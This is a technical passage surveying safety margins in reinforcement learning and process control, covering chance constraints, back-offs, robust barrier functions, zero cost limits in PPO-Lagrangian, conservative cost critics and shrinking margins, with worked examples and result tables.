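In chemical processing, overheating once may ruin a batch, so a low average excess over the temperature limit offers little protection. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) therefore uses a chance constraint, which limits the probability of breaking a rule. This is equivalent to a cost limit in which an episode has a cost of 1 if it breaks the rule at any point and 0 otherwise.

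An engineer can add a safety margin by replacing a requirement g(x) ≤ 0 with g(x) + b ≤ 0, where b is called the back-off. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) notes that a larger back-off makes violations less likely but reduces performance. Its method therefore looks for the smallest back-offs that work, using sampled runs to estimate how often the constraint holds.

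Back-offs grow as a system has more ways to fail. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) splits one joint requirement into a separate requirement for each constraint, and gives each constraint its own back-off at each time step. Suppose a reactor's temperature varies around its planned value with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. Limiting the risk of overheating to 5 per cent at a single moment requires a back-off of 3.3 degrees. If the same 5 per cent has to cover five constraints at 20 moments each, an even split leaves 0.05 per cent for each constraint at each moment, and the back-off doubles to 6.6 degrees. The even split is cautious because a reactor that is too hot at one moment is probably too hot at the next, and the split counts these as separate failures.

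### Robust barrier terms

An ordinary barrier filter allows some violation if a disturbance pushes the system outwards. *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment* (2025) describes the standard result, called input-to-state safety. The system may leave its safe set, but it stays within a larger set whose size depends on the strongest disturbance.

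For the robot on a line, a disturbance that adds up to δ to its speed has the same effect as the imitation errors described earlier. It can carry the robot δ/a past its limit, or 2 centimetres at a = 5 per second and δ = 0.1 metres per second. A robust filter subtracts δ from the permitted speed, a·s:

u ≤ a·s − δ = a (s − δ/a)

The right-hand side is the ordinary filter with its limit moved in by δ/a, so here the robust term is equivalent to a 2-centimetre margin. If the disturbance never occurs, the robot stops 2 centimetres short for no benefit. Increasing a reduces the margin, but at ten updates per second, a can't safely exceed 10, so the margin can't safely go below 1 centimetre.

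*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) makes the same point for more general systems. Stronger robustness terms make the system more cautious, and the loss is greatest when real disturbances are much milder than the assumed worst case. The paper recommends starting with small terms and increasing them until the filter tolerates enough disturbance or the actuators reach their limits. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) instead uses a robust set to bring back a system that has already left its safe set. This also shrinks the certified set and makes the filter more restrictive, so the paper recommends the ordinary set when recovery isn't necessary.

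*Enhancing Robustness of Control Barrier Function* (2025) presents a method that does not require knowing the worst-case disturbance. It adds a resistance that rises near the boundary, creating a buffer zone. A simple version for the robot on a line would be u ≤ a·s − c/s, which keeps the robot from crossing its limit however strong the disturbance δ is. With a = 5 and c = 0.002, the robot stops 2 centimetres from the limit if there is no disturbance, 1.2 centimetres away if δ is 0.1, and 0.2 centimetres away if δ is 1.

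The filter has the same difficulty as log barriers. At a distance of 0.2 centimetres, the permitted speed changes by about 500 metres per second for each metre of distance, so the filter would have to update more than 500 times a second to avoid overshooting. The paper also proposes a version that estimates the current disturbance and corrects for it, which recovers some of the lost performance.

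### When a strict limit stops learning

The formulas so far give the reward the best policy loses under each limit, but a trained policy can lose far more. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, tested PPO-Lagrangian with a cost limit of zero on six tasks built on the video game Doom. The table gives rewards at the easiest level, with costs in brackets.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian, default limit | PPO-Lagrangian, limit of zero | Plain PPO, strict rules |
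|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver weapons | 7.51 (52.4) | 0.01 (0.00) | 13.97 (0.70) |
| Collect items near lava | 42.40 (52.0) | 1.15 (12.5) | 15.47 (1,410) |
| Collect health items | 36.37 (5.3) | 0.01 (0.19) | 18.09 (8.3) |
| Shoot distant targets | 29.09 (5.6) | 0.15 (0.54) | 10.12 (9.4) |
| Descend a cave | 147.24 (45.0) | 194.4 (0.65) | 38.40 (10.0) |
| Detonate barrels | 21.49 (5.6) | 0.03 (0.13) | 3.73 (12.5) |

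PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of zero earned almost nothing on five of the six tasks. Besides setting the limit to zero, the strict version punishes violations within the game, for example by ending the episode when the agent touches lava or making it drop all its weapons when it carries too many. These rules also reduced plain PPO's reward on five tasks. But on the tasks where PPO-Lagrangian failed, PPO earned much more under the same rules, so the rules alone don't explain PPO-Lagrangian's low reward.

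The low rewards also don't show how much reward an agent must give up to be safe, because Tomilin and colleagues designed every task so that an agent can always avoid cost. They attribute the low rewards to exploration, since an agent penalized heavily for each early mistake learns to do very little. In the cave, PPO-Lagrangian did learn to reach the bottom without falling. Tomilin and colleagues suggest gradually lowering the limit to zero but leave this for future work.

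A different method has done much better with a limit of zero. Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling*, train the policy on reward alone and add a second network that multiplies each part of an action by a factor ρ between 0 and 1. This network minimises b × predicted cost − w log ρ, where b and w are weights. The logarithm prevents it from scaling every action to zero. On simulated locomotion tasks, they report up to 126 times fewer violations than earlier methods and returns more than ten times as high.

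These are best cases from three runs per method, and the method doesn't strictly enforce a limit of zero. If predicted cost is proportional to the size of the action and equals k at full size, the best scaling factor is the smaller of w/(bk) and 1. When the action is scaled down, its predicted cost becomes w/b, however dangerous the original was. The approach also depends on smaller actions being safer, which is true of a running robot but not of a car that needs to brake hard.

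### Looser limits that don't help

*OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varied the cost limit on a fixed task, in which four simulated robot hands played a piano piece. Cost measured how far the hands' total motor power exceeded a reference level, and the limits were 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144 per episode. Xu and colleagues trained two algorithms for 5 million steps, with three runs per limit, and scored the playing by F1, which penalises both wrong and missed notes.

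CPO had lower reward and F1 at the two stricter limits than at the two looser ones, as expected if greater safety reduces performance. CUP, which corrects each reward update for cost, had its lowest F1 at the loosest limit. This result, like Ant's lower reward under a looser limit, probably reflects the algorithm's training or chance. F1 and reward may also have diverged. Neither algorithm got its mean cost down to 4.32.

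The loss in performance also depended on what the limit restricted. CPO reduced how far the fingers bent outside a permitted range without lowering reward or F1 compared with plain PPO. Limits on motor power lowered both reward and F1. An engineer could therefore tolerate a much larger margin on finger position than on power.

### Overestimated costs

A designer can add a margin without changing the limit by using a critic that overestimates future cost. If its predictions are always 4 too high, the policy stops at a true cost of 21 instead of the limit of 25, as it would with an ordinary margin. But real overestimates vary from state to state, which changes the slope used to steer the policy toward safer actions.

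In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) try to keep cost estimates cautious while preserving their slope. Their critic raises its cost estimates mainly where they are uncertain, with extra weight on actions whose predicted cost is above average. It also uses nearby confident predictions to fill in uncertain regions. On the level 2 Goal task with a car-like robot, the mean squared error in the slope of predicted cost was 0.10 for their critic, compared with 0.58 for a standard critic and 1.95 for a uniformly conservative one.

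The effect on the trained policies was less clear. The table gives mean reward, with cost in brackets.

| Task | Limit | Standard critic | Conservative critic | Uncertainty-aware critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Goal 1 | 1 | 6.60 (1.02) | 6.56 (1.03) | 6.55 (0.96) |
| Car, Goal 2 | 5 | 7.54 (5.65) | 8.65 (5.28) | 8.84 (5.05) |
| Car, Button 1 | 5 | 5.12 (5.96) | 5.48 (5.57) | 6.38 (6.01) |
| Car, Button 2 | 5 | 2.48 (4.04) | 6.45 (6.49) | 7.69 (6.32) |
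| Robot arm, reach | 5 | 1.98 (3.18) | −1.53 (3.91) | 3.92 (3.20) |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 3.19 (0.32) | 4.13 (2.71) | 3.76 (0.20) |

The conservative critic's policies had more reward than the standard critic's on four of the six tasks and more cost on four. Excess caution should have lowered both, so a distorted slope might be a better explanation. The uncertainty-aware critic improved on the conservative one in both reward and cost on three tasks, but its mean cost was still above the limit on four. Many of the differences are small compared with the spread of the results.

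### Fixed and shrinking margins

A fixed margin reduces reward by the same amount in every episode. If the one-number robot keeps a margin of 0.5 for 10,000 episodes, it loses 22,500 units of reward. Suppose instead that the margin covers an estimation error that shrinks with experience, so that after t episodes the margin is 5/√t, capped at 0.5. It then falls to 0.05 by the end, and the total loss is about 3,900 units.

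Several methods work this way. *Adaptive Tube MPC* (Dey and Bhasin, 2026) starts with a wide tube and narrows it as the controller learns the system's parameters. *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (Lei, Siriya and colleagues, 2026) calculates from the data how far the estimated parameters could be from the true ones, and bases the tube on that range. Its guarantee holds only with high probability, because an unlucky sample could give a range that misses the true values.

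The same idea applies to testing a finished policy. If single-episode costs have a standard deviation of 40, an engineer who tests 100 episodes needs a measured mean of at most 18.4 to be 95 per cent confident that the true mean is below 25. The limit rises to 22.9 with 1,000 episodes and 24.3 with 10,000.

Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, study an agent that doesn't know the limit itself and sees only noisy samples of it. Their constraint requires a safety score to stay above a threshold. A pessimistic agent therefore adds a margin to its estimate of the threshold, and an optimistic agent subtracts one. For each state and action, the margin is

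min(H, 2H √(ln(mSAHT/δ) / N))

where N is the number of visits, H the length of an episode, m the number of constraints, S and A the numbers of states and actions, T the number of episodes, and δ the permitted chance of error.

Zuo and He measure two totals over training. Reward regret is the reward lost compared with the best policy that meets the true threshold, and constraint violation is the total shortfall in safety. They prove that both grow no faster than about √T for both pessimistic and optimistic agents, so the averages per episode shrink towards zero. They conclude that pessimism reduces violations but increases regret, and that optimism does the reverse. A setting between 0 and 1 blends the two.

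The direction of this trade-off is plausible, but the theorems give only upper bounds and so don't establish it. With one constraint, the two bounds on violation are almost the same. The bounds on regret differ more, because the pessimistic one has an extra factor of about √(SA) in one of its terms. The theory also assumes that some policy meets even the pessimistic threshold with room to spare, which is hard to satisfy while the margin is large. With 20 states, 4 actions, 50-step episodes, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the margin stays at its maximum until the agent has tried an action about 80 times in the same state at the same step. Reducing it to a tenth of the maximum takes about 8,200 tries.

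More data reduces only the uncertainty that comes from having too little of it. It doesn't correct a faulty cost measure or make individual episodes less variable, so a margin that covers either problem has to stay. Margins may also need to grow again, for example when rain changes a car's tyre grip. Zuo and He allow for change by estimating the threshold from only the most recent fraction of episodes. If they use the latest half and the threshold changes after 10,000 episodes, old samples remain in the estimate until episode 20,000. The margin depends only on the number of visits, so it can stay small until then even though the estimate is wrong.
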